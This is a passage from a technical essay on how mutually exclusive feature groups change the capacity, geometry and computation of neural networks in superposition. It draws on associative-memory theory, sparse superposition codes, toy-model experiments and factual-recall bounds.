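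A hand calculation with two groups of 500 features shows how much exclusivity can affect the lower bound. The network must compute all 250,000 useful ANDs in any required order. Each test input activates one feature from each group, and the network may be wrong on inputs with a total probability of 10 per cent.

If all 250,000 pairs are equally common, the bound is about 3.2 million bits. If the frequency of a pair is instead proportional to 1/r, where r is its rank with the most common pair ranked first, the 68,000 most common pairs account for 90 per cent of the inputs. A table that gives the output position of each takes about 1.2 million bits, and the network can ignore the other pairs. If the frequency is proportional to 1/r², six pairs account for 90 per cent of the inputs, and the table takes only 108 bits.

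Uneven frequencies can nearly eliminate the bound, whereas exclusivity alone reduces it by only one or two bits per output. If inputs were drawn from each group independently and uniformly, all pairs would be equally common even though the features within each group exclude one another. Uneven frequencies can come from dependence between the groups or from some features being more common than others.

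### Memories with one active neuron per cluster

Associative memories give an independent check on how exclusivity affects the capacity of parameters. An associative memory stores patterns in the connections between its neurons and recovers a whole pattern from part of it. In *Sparse neural networks with large learning diversity*, Gripon and Berrou (2011) divided the neurons into clusters and allowed only one active neuron per cluster, so each cluster is an exclusive group.

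To store a message, the network switches on the connections between all of the message's neurons. Connections are either on or off, and different messages can share them. To complete a partial message, the network counts each neuron's connections to the active neurons and activates the neuron with the highest count in each cluster.

Gripon and Berrou bound the number of messages by counting one bit for each possible connection and dividing the total by the number of bits in a message. A network of 2,048 neurons in four clusters of 512 has about 1.57 million possible connections, and each message takes 4 × log₂ 512 = 36 bits, so the bound is about 44,000 messages.

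If any four of the 2,048 neurons could form a message, a message would take 39.4 bits and there would be 2.1 million possible connections. Dividing the connections by the bits per message, as before, would give about 53,000. Exclusivity lowers this bound by 18 per cent because it removes a quarter of the connections, since neurons in the same cluster never connect, but shortens the messages by only 9 per cent.

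Gripon and Berrou point out that their bound applies to messages stored in a particular order, and that a memory can exceed it because it only has to store the set of messages, not their order. Subtracting the bits needed to record the order raises the clustered network's limit to about 74,000 messages.

These upper limits come from counting bits, and a particular recall rule may fall short of them. *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* (Gripon, Heusel and colleagues, 2015) proves how many messages the clustered network can recall and compares that network with Willshaw's older model, which has the same on-or-off connections but no clusters. Both models have N neurons, about log N (natural logarithm) of which are active in each message.

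The two models have the same capacity. If the networks store αN²/(log N)² random messages and α is below −log(1 − 1/e), about 0.46, the probability that a given message survives one step of recall without any error tends to 1 as N grows. Gripon and colleagues print a different formula in their theorem for the clustered model, but it looks like a slip, since they use the one above in the rest of the paper. They also prove that recall fails above 0.46 in Willshaw's model, but they don't prove this for the clustered model. Erasing half of a message lowers the bound on α to about 0.15 in both models.

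The constants are identical because clusters rule out some of the neurons that could wrongly join a message but barely change how many there are. After α(N/log N)² messages, a typical pair of neurons that could connect has done so with probability 1 − e^(−α), with or without clusters. A wrong neuron can join a message only if it connects to all of the roughly log N active neurons, which happens with probability (1 − e^(−α))^(log N). There are about N candidates, and the expected number that connect to every active neuron goes to zero exactly when α is below 0.46.

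The classical Hopfield network, whose messages are not sparse, stores only about N/(2 log N) messages. Much of the advantage Gripon and Berrou found over it therefore comes from having few active neurons per message. Willshaw's model has the same advantage without exclusivity.

Löwe and Vermet (2026), in *On Associative Neural Networks for Sparse Patterns with Large Capacities*, extend both models to connections that join n neurons at a time instead of two. They prove that Willshaw's model can then store on the order of Nⁿ/(log N)ⁿ messages, while the clustered model stores on the order of cⁿ, where c is the number of neurons per cluster. This difference may not come from exclusivity, because their clustered model also has a much larger share of its neurons active. It has many small clusters, with c growing only as the logarithm of the number of clusters.

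In both cases, the capacity grows as the nth power of the ratio of total neurons to active neurons, which is N/log N without clusters and c with them, so the gap appears to come from the difference in sparsity. The results also show only that these capacities are achievable, in the sense that any one chosen message is stable with high probability. They don't show that all the messages are stable at once, or that the clustered model couldn't store more.

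### Bits needed to name an active set

Parameters determine what a layer can compute, but its activations must also carry enough information to identify which features are active. If any 10 of 1,000 features can be active, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets, and identifying one takes 77.8 bits. If the features form ten exclusive groups of 100 with one active feature in each, there are 10²⁰ possible sets, and identifying one takes 66.4 bits. Exclusivity therefore reduces the information needed by 11.4 bits, or 15 per cent. For groups of equal size, the reduction is at most log₂ e, about 1.44 bits, per active feature.

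Shi and colleagues give the corresponding lower bound on width. If every activation lies between −R and R and the layer can distinguish values only when they are at least δ apart, d activations carry at most d·log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits. With 16 distinguishable values per activation, the free combinations need at least 20 dimensions and the exclusive groups need at least 17.

A family of codes for noisy communication, called sparse regression codes, comes close to limits of this kind, and its standard form uses exclusive groups. In *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size*, Barron and Joseph (2010) divide a large collection of random vectors, called the dictionary, into L sections of B vectors each. To send a message, the sender chooses one vector from each section and transmits their sum. The receiver gets this sum plus random noise and has to work out which vectors were chosen.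 This is mathematically the same as the standard model of superposition with noise, with each vector as a feature direction and each section as an exclusive group.

The maximum rate of reliable transmission is C = ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits per transmitted number, where P is the average signal power and σ² is the noise variance. Barron and Joseph prove that their codes work reliably at every rate below C. The receiver picks the combination that best fits the signal by least squares. The section size B can be a fixed power of L, with an exponent of about 2.6 when the signal has 20 times the power of the noise and about 1.6 when it has 100 times.

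This doesn't require exclusivity. Barron and Joseph also consider codes that allow any L vectors from the dictionary. Such a code has about e^L times as many messages, so it can provide the same number of messages with a dictionary smaller by a factor of about e. But they prefer one vector per section because it makes the code simpler to use and analyse. For small L the factor is somewhat below e. For example, about 457 freely combining features have as many possible active sets of size ten as 1,000 features in ten exclusive groups.

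For any kind of code, the length of the message in transmitted numbers is its number of bits divided by the rate. If the signal has 15 times the power of the noise, C is 2 bits per transmitted number, and the example with ten active features ideally needs 33 numbers with groups and 39 without. Codes this short wouldn't reach the ideal, but the comparison shows roughly how much the groups shorten the message.

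The least-squares receiver may have to search an enormous number of combinations. *Fast Sparse Superposition Codes have Exponentially Small Error Probability for R < C* (2012) gives a practical alternative that works in steps. At each step, this receiver compares the received signal with every vector in the dictionary, accepts the vectors whose match exceeds a threshold, and subtracts them before the next step. At rates below C, its probability of error falls exponentially with the number of sections. *Capacity-achieving Sparse Superposition Codes via Approximate Message Passing Decoding* (2015) analyses another iterative receiver for the same codes, in the limit of an infinitely large dictionary.

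Both of these fast methods vary the power across sections. According to Barron and Joseph, if every section has equal power, the step-by-step receiver is reliable only up to a rate of P/(2(P + σ²)) nats per number. When the signal is 15 times as powerful as the noise, that is 0.68 bits per number, about a third of C. Yes-or-no features whose directions all have the same length are closer to the equal-power case, so a layer using this receiver would need about three times the ideal width.

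Even the fast receivers do more computation than a single read-off. We can't determine how much exclusivity reduces the width a read-off needs by counting active sets. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues list the effect of correlated features on this width among the comparisons that researchers have yet to make.

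## Packing exclusive features into few dimensions

If each read-off has a threshold, two dimensions can store an exclusive group of any size. The precision of the activations then limits the group's size, because the differences between features shrink as more of them share the two dimensions.

### Interference within a group and between groups

Suppose the read-off for feature i has weights b_i, scaled so that feature i reads 1 when it is active alone. Any other active feature j adds b_i·φ_j to the reading, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With exclusive groups there are only three cases:

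- If feature i is active, its reading is 1 plus one term from each other active group.
- If a different member j of the same group is active, the reading is b_i·φ_j plus the terms from the other groups.
- If the whole group is inactive, only the terms from the other groups remain.

Overlap within a group therefore never changes the active member's reading. If "May" and "June" have similar directions, a token that is "May" still gives "May" a reading of exactly 1, apart from interference from other groups. The overlap can only make the inactive "June" look active, and only if the overlap is positive, because a ReLU turns negative readings into zero.

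Exclusivity within groups does not limit interference between them. If s groups are active and features from different groups overlap by at most μ, an active feature's reading can be off by as much as (s − 1)μ, the same as if all features could combine freely.

### A simplex, opposite pairs and a circle

For a single group, the problem is to fit k directions into as few dimensions as possible without any inactive member reading as active.

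In a simplex, every pair of directions is separated by the same angle, which is as wide as possible. The three arrows at 120 degrees are the simplex for k = 3. In general, each pair has an overlap of −1/(k − 1). Because this is negative, a ReLU recovers the features exactly. But the simplex needs k − 1 dimensions, so the twelve months need 11, only one fewer than if each month had its own dimension.

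Storing two features on each axis, one at +1 and the other at −1, halves the number of dimensions, so the twelve months take six. When January is active, the readout is −1 for the opposite month and 0 for the other ten. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the results are again exact without a bias.

If no two directions may overlap positively, no arrangement fits more directions than opposite pairs do. If we remove one direction v and project the others onto the space perpendicular to v, the overlap of two projected directions equals their old overlap minus the product of their overlaps with v (for directions of length 1). That product can't be negative, because neither factor is positive, so the projected directions still don't overlap positively. Only a direction exactly opposite to v vanishes in the projection, so each step removes one dimension and at most two directions. Repeating the step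 until no dimensions remain shows that d dimensions hold at most 2d directions.

This limit applies when each feature is read using its own direction. With separate weights for reading, three dimensions are enough for any k. The features lie on a circle in two of the dimensions, and the third is 1 whenever any member of the group is active, so it can act as a bias.

With an actual bias, the circle needs only two dimensions. Space the k directions evenly around it, like the hours on a clock face. Each direction overlaps with its two neighbours by c = cos(2π/k), which is 0.866 for twelve features, and with all the others by less. Subtracting c from every reading brings the neighbours to zero and the rest below zero. Dividing by 1 − c then restores the active feature to 1:

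reading of feature i = ReLU((φ_i·a − c)/(1 − c)).

This is exact for every k of four or more, and it also gives zero everywhere when no member of the group is active. Elhage and colleagues saw the same mechanism in small trained networks that stored five independent features in two dimensions as a pentagon. These networks had a slightly negative bias, which cut off the positive interference, and weights rescaled to compensate.

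### The cost in precision

Dividing by 1 − c also multiplies any noise in the activations.

| Arrangement | Dimensions, k = 12 | Dimensions, k = 100 | Noise factor, k = 12 | Noise factor, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 11 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite pairs | 6 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 2 | 2 | 7.5 | 507 |

For large k, the circle's noise factor is about k²/(2π²), so doubling the number of features makes it four times as large. Activations therefore have to be rounded more finely as the circle grows. With opposite pairs, each activation only has to take the values −1, 0 and 1. On a circle of twelve features, a threshold halfway between an active feature and its neighbours works if each activation has about 20 distinguishable levels. A circle of 100 features needs about 1,400 levels.

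Much of this sensitivity to error comes from checking each feature separately. A decoder that compares all the readings and picks the nearest of the 100 points tolerates errors of up to 0.031, while a fixed threshold on one reading tolerates only 0.001. But a single neuron in the next layer can't make that comparison.

The circle also works only for features with a fixed strength. If one of twelve features on a circle is active at less than 87 per cent of full strength, it reads as absent. A simplex or an opposite pair gives the correct reading at any strength.

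Interference from other groups acts like noise, so tight packing within a group makes overlap between groups more harmful. On a circle of twelve, a single active feature from another group with an overlap of −0.07 makes an active feature read as absent. In an opposite pair with its threshold at 1/2, an active feature would still read as present with seven such overlaps. Circles are therefore practical only if the groups' planes are nearly perpendicular to each other. If the groups are perpendicular, 1,000 features in ten groups of 100 take 990 dimensions when arranged as simplexes, 500 as opposite pairs and 20 as circles.

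Many arrangements lie between the circle and opposite pairs. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) study image classifiers, whose categories form an exclusive group because each image has one label. They ask which arrangement of length-1 directions keeps every category as far as possible from the convex hull of the others, which is the set of all their weighted averages. This distance is the reciprocal of the noise factor when there is always one active category.

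An evenly spaced circle is provably optimal in two dimensions, and a simplex is provably optimal for up to d + 1 categories in d dimensions. For d + 2 to 2d categories, the best distance is exactly 1, which opposite pairs achieve. For twelve categories, such as the months, the simplex reaches 12/11, so opposite pairs have 8 per cent less distance but use five fewer dimensions. The simplex loses this advantage if "no month" is also possible, because every feature in either arrangement is at distance 1 from zero.

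Jiang and colleagues also give a formula that bounds the distance for larger numbers of categories. For 100 categories in six dimensions, it guarantees a distance of at least 0.079, so the noise factor is at most 13. The factor is 507 on a circle, which lies in two dimensions, so adding four dimensions removes nearly all of it.

Their experiments are consistent with this. When they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs with different numbers of dimensions in its last layer, accuracy closely followed the best possible distance and fell slowly as the number of dimensions decreased. They also squeezed four categories into two dimensions, and in all five training runs cats and dogs ended up next to each other instead of on opposite sides. Fixing them on opposite sides gave 89.95 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.90 and 92.13 per cent for the other two layouts.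 Accuracy depends on which features are neighbours as well as on their spacing, because real inputs aren't perfectly clean examples of their category.

A language model can make a similar trade. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track the number of characters since the last break. These counts are exclusive because each token has only one. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among these averages, which lie along a twisting curve. Changing the activations within those six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line.

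The precision is limited, however, and probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to identify the count were typically off by five characters. Mistaking 42 for 45 usually does little harm because character counts are ordered, but mistaking May for June is wrong. A group without a natural order may not tolerate this much compression.

### Why the circle needs a threshold

A weighted sum plus a constant can't accurately read features off the circle. Suppose the read-off for feature i is within ε of the correct value on every input. Then it is at least 1 − ε at φ_i and at least −ε at zero. The point halfway between feature i's two neighbours is c·φ_i, which lies on the line from zero to φ_i, so the read-off there is at least c(1 − ε) − (1 − c)ε = c − ε. But the read-off there is also the average of its values at the two neighbours, which is at most ε. So ε is at least c/2, which is 0.43 for twelve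 features and 0.499 for 100.

A linear read-off is still inaccurate when fitted to minimise the average error instead of the worst error. If exactly one of twelve equally common features is active at a time, the best linear read-off gives 0.25 for the active feature and 0.23 for its neighbours, and explains only 18 per cent of the variance.

Opposite pairs have the same problem in a milder form. Shi and colleagues calculate that, for two independent features in one dimension, the best linear read-off explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. If the features are exclusive and each has frequency p, a hand calculation gives a share of 1/(2(1 − p)). At p = 0.01 this is 50.5 per cent, so exclusivity hardly helps. The share reaches 100 per cent only at p = 1/2, when one of the two features is always active and the pair amounts to a single yes-or-no feature.

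To read k exclusive features exactly without a threshold, a layer needs k dimensions, or k − 1 if there is always an active feature. It needs far fewer if some error is acceptable. For a million exclusive features and an error of up to 1/2, the formula of Garg and colleagues gives about 227 dimensions. This number still grows with the logarithm of k, whereas features placed on a circle and read with thresholds need only two dimensions for any k.

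### Does the lower bound on width survive?

Garg and colleagues' lower bound of order (s²/log s) · log(m/s) relies on activating s interfering features together, which is impossible if any two of them belong to the same exclusive group.

A weaker bound still holds for exclusive features. If we choose one feature from each of the g groups, these g features can combine freely, up to s at a time, so the theorem applies to them with g in place of m. For a million features in 10,000 groups of 100, with ten active, this lowers the bound by 40 per cent. The bound still grows nearly quadratically with s as long as there are many more groups than active features.

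With few groups, the quadratic bound no longer holds. If there are exactly s groups and each has its own block of dimensions, perpendicular to the others, the groups don't interfere with each other. Linear read-offs then need a width of order log(m/s)/ε² in each block, so the total grows only in proportion to s. For a million features in ten groups and an error of up to 1/2, the formula of Garg and colleagues gives about 1,900 dimensions, compared with 22,700 for ten freely combining features out of a million. Placing each group's features on a circle and reading them with thresholds would in theory take only 20 dimensions, but a circle of 100,000 features multiplies noise by about 500 million.

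These arguments are derived by hand from the published theorem. The lower bound on width for many groups contains log(g/s), while the width of the general construction with random directions contains log m. These two terms can differ greatly when the groups are very large compared with their number. How much extra width large groups require is an open question.

### Where training places exclusive features

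Elhage and colleagues tested exclusive features in networks that compress a list of features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it using the same weights, a bias and a ReLU. One experiment used four features, grouped into two exclusive pairs, and a layer of two dimensions. Each pair was inactive with some fixed probability. Otherwise the researchers picked one of its two features at random and gave it a strength between 0 and 1. They trained several networks, and the two features of each pair ended up pointing in opposite directions.

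A hand calculation shows why training would favour this layout. If each exclusive pair shares an axis, the reconstruction is exact. If each axis instead holds one feature from each pair, and each pair is active on a tenth of the inputs, the two features on an axis are active together on 1 input in 400 and partly cancel. This gives a small average squared error of about 0.0017.

Four features in two dimensions is an easy case because a perfect solution exists. Huang and Hahn trained the same kind of network on a harder case, with 40 features in two exclusive groups of 20 and a layer of 12 dimensions. Each group had no active features on a quarter of the inputs and one on the rest, with a random strength between 0 and 1. After training, every feature was perpendicular to all the features in the other group. Each group occupied five dimensions, so the network seems to have left two of the 12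 unused. The network left 5.9 per cent of the variance in the features unexplained.

Five dimensions can hold at most ten directions without positive overlap. Each group has 20 features, so some features within a group must overlap positively, although the network avoided overlap between groups. The network also didn't pack each group into a circle, which would have taken only two dimensions. This may be partly because the features vary in strength and a circle can't represent weak ones.

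The separation between groups depends on how often both are active. In the main experiment, both were active on 56 per cent of inputs. When Huang and Hahn made each group inactive three quarters of the time, both were active on only 6 per cent, and the groups began to overlap slightly. The unexplained variance was then 3.5 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent when the groups were inactive half the time or never. These networks trained until they converged, so the 5.9 per cent unexplained variance in the main experiment may partly reflect shorter training.

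The unexplained variance also depended on the network's width. With four groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features, it was 1.6 per cent in 16 dimensions, 6.6 per cent in 12 and 16.6 per cent in 10. In the narrowest network, the two groups of 15 shared dimensions. Their individual features were rarer than those of the small groups, so errors on any one of them added less to the loss. The separation also appeared at a larger scale, with 400 features in four groups and 64 dimensions, where 3.3 per cent of the variance remained unexplained.

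If two supposedly exclusive features are represented by opposite directions and both are active, they cancel and both read as absent. If the months are arranged on a circle, January and March being active together makes February read as active too.

Huang and Hahn argue from these results that mutual exclusion may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity. Their experiments support the narrower claim that networks use exclusivity when it is present in the data. Networks also put sparse independent features into superposition, as in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, although such features are nearly exclusive.

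Related evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports on transformers trained to predict sequences that several hidden processes generate together. At the start of training, the activations related to different processes overlapped almost completely. By the end, each process had its own set of dimensions, nearly perpendicular to the rest, even when some processes depended on others.

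### Searching for groups in language models

In a real language model, nobody knows the features in advance, so Huang and Hahn developed a method that works from activations alone. It rotates the activation space and divides it into blocks of dimensions, then adjusts the rotation so that, within each block, every activation is as close as possible to its nearest neighbour. If a block contains a single exclusive group, its activations lie along lines, one for each feature, and neighbours are close, but if it mixes two groups, their combinations spread over planes and neighbours are further apart. During training, the method merges blocks that share too much information. In the toy network with two groups of 20, it recovered the correct division almost perfectly.

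They first applied it to GPT-2 Small, an older language model where earlier research had traced how certain information moves between layers. In each of five tests, they replaced one block's activations with those from an altered sentence and measured the effect on the model's output. If the blocks match the model's own variables, one block should account for most of the effect. They scored this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the effect is spread evenly and close to 1 when one block accounts for all of it. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 to 0.56 for five alternatives. They regard scores above 0.6 as satisfactory.

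The comparison probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, because Huang and Hahn chose its settings using the same five tests. The 24 combinations of settings they tried scored between 0.52 and 0.71. The best alternative grouped features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe activations as sums of a few learned directions. Before correcting for block size, this alternative concentrated the effect more strongly than Huang and Hahn's method did in two of the five tests.

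Many of the blocks were easy to interpret. In one layer, separate blocks represented the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. The values of the current token are exclusive by definition, as are those of the previous token and the position. Topics are less clearly exclusive, because a text can have more than one.

Huang and Hahn also tested two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, with prompts that contradicted what the models had learned. One prompt stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asked the model to name the field. The model could answer "Literature" from the prompt or "Physics" from memory. In Qwen, a block of 256 dimensions affected only the use of remembered facts, and a block of 64 affected only the use of the prompt. Gemma also had blocks that mainly affected one or the other.

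These findings are good evidence that language models keep different variables in different dimensions. They are weaker evidence about how tightly the values of one variable are packed. The method can only produce perpendicular blocks, so it can't test whether perpendicular blocks describe the model better than overlapping ones. In the language models, it also starts with blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so it would miss a group such as the twelve months if they were stored in a plane. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that variables with only a few values probably occupy spaces too small for the method to find.

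## Computing with exclusive inputs on shared neurons

Exclusive features are easier both to store and to compute with. Many pairs of features can share a neuron without error, provided the two features in each pair come from different exclusive groups.

### One neuron for many pairs

Suppose each input contains a date, with at most one month and at most one day of the week. A neuron with a bias of −1 adds the features "June", "July", "August", "Saturday" and "Sunday", each with weight 1. The sum before the bias is then 0, 1 or 2, so the neuron outputs exactly 1 for a summer weekend and 0 for any other date. In general, a neuron that adds some members of group A and some of group B computes "one of these As and one of these Bs". Features from other groups add no error, because the neuron has no connection to them.

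If June and July could be active together, they would wrongly make the neuron fire on a weekday. The random-subset neurons of Hänni and colleagues have this problem because any two features in a neuron's subset make it fire.

To recover a single pair, such as "July and Sunday", the read-off averages the neurons that include both, as in the random-subset construction. If each neuron includes each month and each day with probability p, there are four cases:

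- On a Sunday in July, the average is exactly 1.
- On another day in July, or a Sunday in another month, it is about p.
- If both the month and the day are wrong, it is about p².
- If the date has no month or no day, it is exactly 0.

In a random-subset layer, every other active feature adds about p to the reading when July or Sunday is active. If ten features are active and July is one of them, the other nine can all contribute, so p has to be about nine times smaller to keep the error the same. The layer then has to be much wider, because a pair shares p² times the width in neurons, and the reading is reliable only if it averages over enough of them.

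### Reserved neurons or random subsets

Each group-aware neuron works for only one pair of groups, so a layer with g groups needs g(g − 1)/2 separate sets of them, but a single set of random-subset neurons covers all pairs of features.

A hand calculation with a standard bound on random samples shows when reserving neurons is worthwhile. For a fixed error, reserved neurons need a total width of order g² log k, where k is the number of features in a group, while random subsets need order s³ log m. The table gives widths that guarantee an error below 1/2 for a million features in groups of equal size, though smaller widths may also work.

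| Groups | Most features active at once | Reserved neurons | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 190,000 | 1.9 million |
| 30 | 10 | 1.7 million | 1.9 million |
| 30 | 30 | 1.7 million | 50 million |
| 100 | 10 | 17 million | 1.9 million |

With ten active features, reserved neurons give a smaller width than random subsets up to about 31 groups. With more groups, most reserved neurons belong to pairs of groups that are inactive on any given input, and random subsets need fewer neurons. Reserved neurons save the most when nearly every group is active, because their number doesn't depend on s. If s equals g, they reduce the width by a factor of order s. All of these widths are far below the 450 billion neurons needed to give every useful AND its own neuron in the ten-group case.

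The width of both designs grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of features, so exclusivity can't reduce it by a power of m. The width does grow as a power of m when the inputs are noisy. In the ten-group example, each reserved neuron adds about 48,000 features. If each feature has an independent random error of size δ, the total error is about 219δ. A random-subset neuron in the same example adds about 25,000 features and has a total error of about 158δ. Exclusivity doesn't reduce this noise, because nearly all of it comes from inactive features. Smaller subsets reduce the noise but require more neurons. Balancing the two gives a width of order m^(2/3) for both designs, if the number of groups is fixed and δ is about one over the square root of the width.

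A designer who controls how the inputs are stored can avoid the noise in a single layer by making each feature's direction mark the neurons that the feature feeds. The activations then already contain the required sums, and the layer only has to subtract 1 and apply the ReLU. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, use a shortcut of this kind at the start of their network. They note that it stops working from the second layer on, because the network then has to compute intermediate results itself and place them where later layers can use them. The shortcut works equally well with and without exclusivity.

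The counting bound for an arbitrary list of m′ ANDs also keeps its power of m′, because exclusivity barely lowers it.

### Two networks that recognise names

A small task illustrates two ways to use exclusive inputs. The input features are the first and last names of eight famous athletes, including Babe Ruth, Peyton Manning and Michael Jordan. Each input activates one first name and one last name, and the network must determine whether they belong to the same person.

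The first solution, the additive network, uses six group-aware neurons. Each athlete gets a different three-bit number. For each bit, one neuron covers the four athletes whose bit is 1 and another covers the four whose bit is 0. Each neuron adds the inputs for its four athletes' first and last names and has a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 when both input names belong to those athletes.

The number of active neurons equals the number of bits on which the two names agree. The network adds the six outputs, subtracts 2.5 and accepts the name if the result is positive. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons and scores 0.5. "Peyton Ruth" activates two and scores −0.5, and "Babe Jordan" activates none and scores −2.5.

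When N is a power of two, this design needs 2 log₂ N neurons for N people. It saves nothing for four people, who need four neurons, but 64 people need only 12 and about a million need 40.

The second solution, the subtractive network, uses two neurons for any number of people. It gives each first name a different score and the matching last name the opposite score. For example, Babe has +1 and Ruth −1, Peyton has +2 and Manning −2, and Michael has +3 and Jordan −3. One neuron computes ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x), where x is the sum of the two scores. The network rejects the name if either neuron fires. "Peyton Manning" gives 2 − 2 = 0, so neither neuron fires and the network accepts it. "Peyton Ruth" gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the first neuron fires and the network rejects it.

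This works only if no name belongs to more than one person. Suppose the list contained Michael Jordan, Michael Johnson and Magic Johnson. Jordan and Johnson would both need the opposite of Michael's score, and Magic would need the same score as Michael. The network would then accept "Magic Jordan".

A six-neuron network trained on the eight athletes learned a mix of the two designs. A couple of its neurons added evidence for famous names, as in the additive network, while others formed pairs that fired for mismatched names. The subtractive design was discovered in this network, and the two-neuron version came later.

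Networks with only two neurons can also learn the subtractive solution. Training found it reliably when the scores started out negative and the neurons used a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them. From other starting points, training needed help, such as noise from small batches of data, to avoid getting stuck. Once learned, the solution was fairly stable. Random changes of about 10 per cent to each parameter reduced the accuracy, but further training restored it, although recovery was harder after larger changes.

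### How two neurons can satisfy the counting bound

A two-neuron network can recognise any number of people without violating the counting bound, because its weights contain enough bits. For 64 people, an architecture that can implement any matching of first and last names needs at least log₂(64!) ≈ 296 bits of parameters.

The subtractive network can use the same first-name scores for every matching, but each last name must then have one of 64 scores. This takes 6 bits per last name, or 384 bits in total. The additive network also needs 384 bits for its last names, because a six-bit code determines each last name's connections. To handle more people, the additive network needs more neurons with one-bit weights, while the subtractive network needs more precise weights on the same number of neurons. For a million people, neighbouring scores in the subtractive network differ by only a millionth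 of the largest score.

The bound on width doesn't apply to either network, because every name has its own input, which makes the layers non-square. With 64 people, each neuron has 128 incoming weights, so two neurons have 256. If the names arrived in superposition in a few dimensions, two neurons would have only a few weights, and most of the information about the matching would have to be in the input directions or in very precise weights.

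Both networks also output only whether the name is famous. The subtractive network's two neurons are both inactive for every famous name, so a later layer can't use them to identify the person. In the additive network, the active neurons still encode the person's three-bit number.

### What happens with three names

Both networks rely on receiving exactly one first name and one last name. If Babe, Peyton and Jordan are all active, their scores of +1, +2 and −3 add up to zero, so the subtractive network reports a famous name even though no two of the three belong together. The sum is also zero when no names are active, so the subtractive network accepts an empty input, which the additive network correctly rejects.

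The additive network does worse with three names. Each bit has only two values, so at least two of any three names share a value and activate that bit's neuron. The three bits therefore contribute at least 3 in total, which is above the threshold, so the network accepts every combination of three names.

With eight athletes, 224 possible inputs contain two first names and one last name. Of these, 56 include an athlete's full name and 168 don't. If the subtractive network uses the scores 1 to 8, it wrongly accepts 12 of the 168. It also rejects all 56 inputs that it should accept, because the extra first name always leaves a remainder. The additive network accepts all 224, so it is wrong on 168.

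Using only odd scores would remove the 12 false matches, because two odd numbers add up to an even number, which an odd score can't cancel. Each score would need one more bit. But no choice of scores prevents the missed matches, because any extra name with a nonzero score disturbs the cancellation.

In both designs, exclusivity lets every name connect to many or all of the neurons. If names could combine freely, each neuron would have to connect to a much smaller share of them, as in the random-subset construction.

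### Facts about one subject at a time

When exactly one feature is active at a time, a network can memorise the answer for each feature. Adler and Shavit reject memorisation as too inefficient for pairwise ANDs, but it can suit factual recall. A network that names countries' capitals, for example, only has to respond to one country at a time.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) studies how many facts a layer can store this way. Each of N subjects and each possible answer has a random unit vector in d dimensions. The memory is a d × d matrix that maps a subject's vector to an output, and the network chooses the answer whose vector best matches that output.

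The simplest such matrix is a sum with one term per fact. The term for "France → Paris" multiplies the direction of "Paris" by the overlap between the input and the direction of "France". When the input is "France", this term produces "Paris" at full strength, and the terms for other countries produce small amounts of their own capitals. The facts interfere even though only one subject is active, because they all share the same weights.

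Nichani and colleagues prove that this memory recalls every fact if d² is larger than N by a factor of some power of log N and no two subjects have the same answer. So the number of facts can be nearly as large as the number of parameters. If the subjects' directions had to be perpendicular, the layer could store only d facts.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that, for Gaussian random directions, a matrix can recall all n facts if d² is above 2n log n (natural logarithm), and no matrix can if d² is below that. A rough estimate explains the formula. The correct answer scores about 1, and each wrong answer has a random score of typical size √n/d. The largest of n such scores is about √(2 log n) times the typical size, and it reaches 1 when d² = 2n log n. For a million facts, the threshold width d is about 5,300.

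The logarithm comes from requiring the right answer to rank above every other answer. Barnfield and colleagues also study a weaker goal, where the right answer has to rank near the top. By their formula, about 4.1 parameters per fact are enough to place it in the top 10 per cent for nearly all facts, while ranking it first for all of a million facts takes about 28.

Their rough estimate also shows how much it helps to have only one active subject. If s subjects were active together and the memory had to rank all s correct answers above the others, the noise would be √s times larger. The memory would then need about 2sn log n parameters, so exclusivity reduces the number of parameters needed by a factor of about s. This extension is a hand calculation and not part of the theorem.

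Nichani and colleagues show a similar counting bound for facts: storing N random facts with M possible answers takes at least N log₂ M bits, or about 20 million bits for a million facts with a million possible answers. They also mention earlier constructions that memorise N labels with only about √N parameters, each of which needs about √N bits. Like the subtractive network, these constructions use fewer parameters but need more precision in each.

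### Questions with a subject and a relation

Many questions combine a subject with a relation, such as "France" with "capital". The subjects form one exclusive group and the relations another, so each fact depends on one feature from each group.

Nichani and colleagues construct a one-layer transformer for this task. Its attention component, which moves information between tokens, picks out the subject and the relation from irrelevant tokens and adds their directions. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer made of ordinary neuron layers, then converts the sum into the answer. With S subjects and R relations, the MLP needs on the order of SR parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of facts their trained transformers could store also grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

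*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler construction for looking up a pair. The input for each pair (i, j) has +1 at position i and −1 at position j. Each neuron applies a ReLU to its own position and multiplies the result by a weighted sum of all positions. Only position i is positive, so only neuron i can produce an output, and its weight on position j determines the answer. With d positions, the network can store a freely chosen number for each of the d(d − 1) pairs, using about two parameters per pair.

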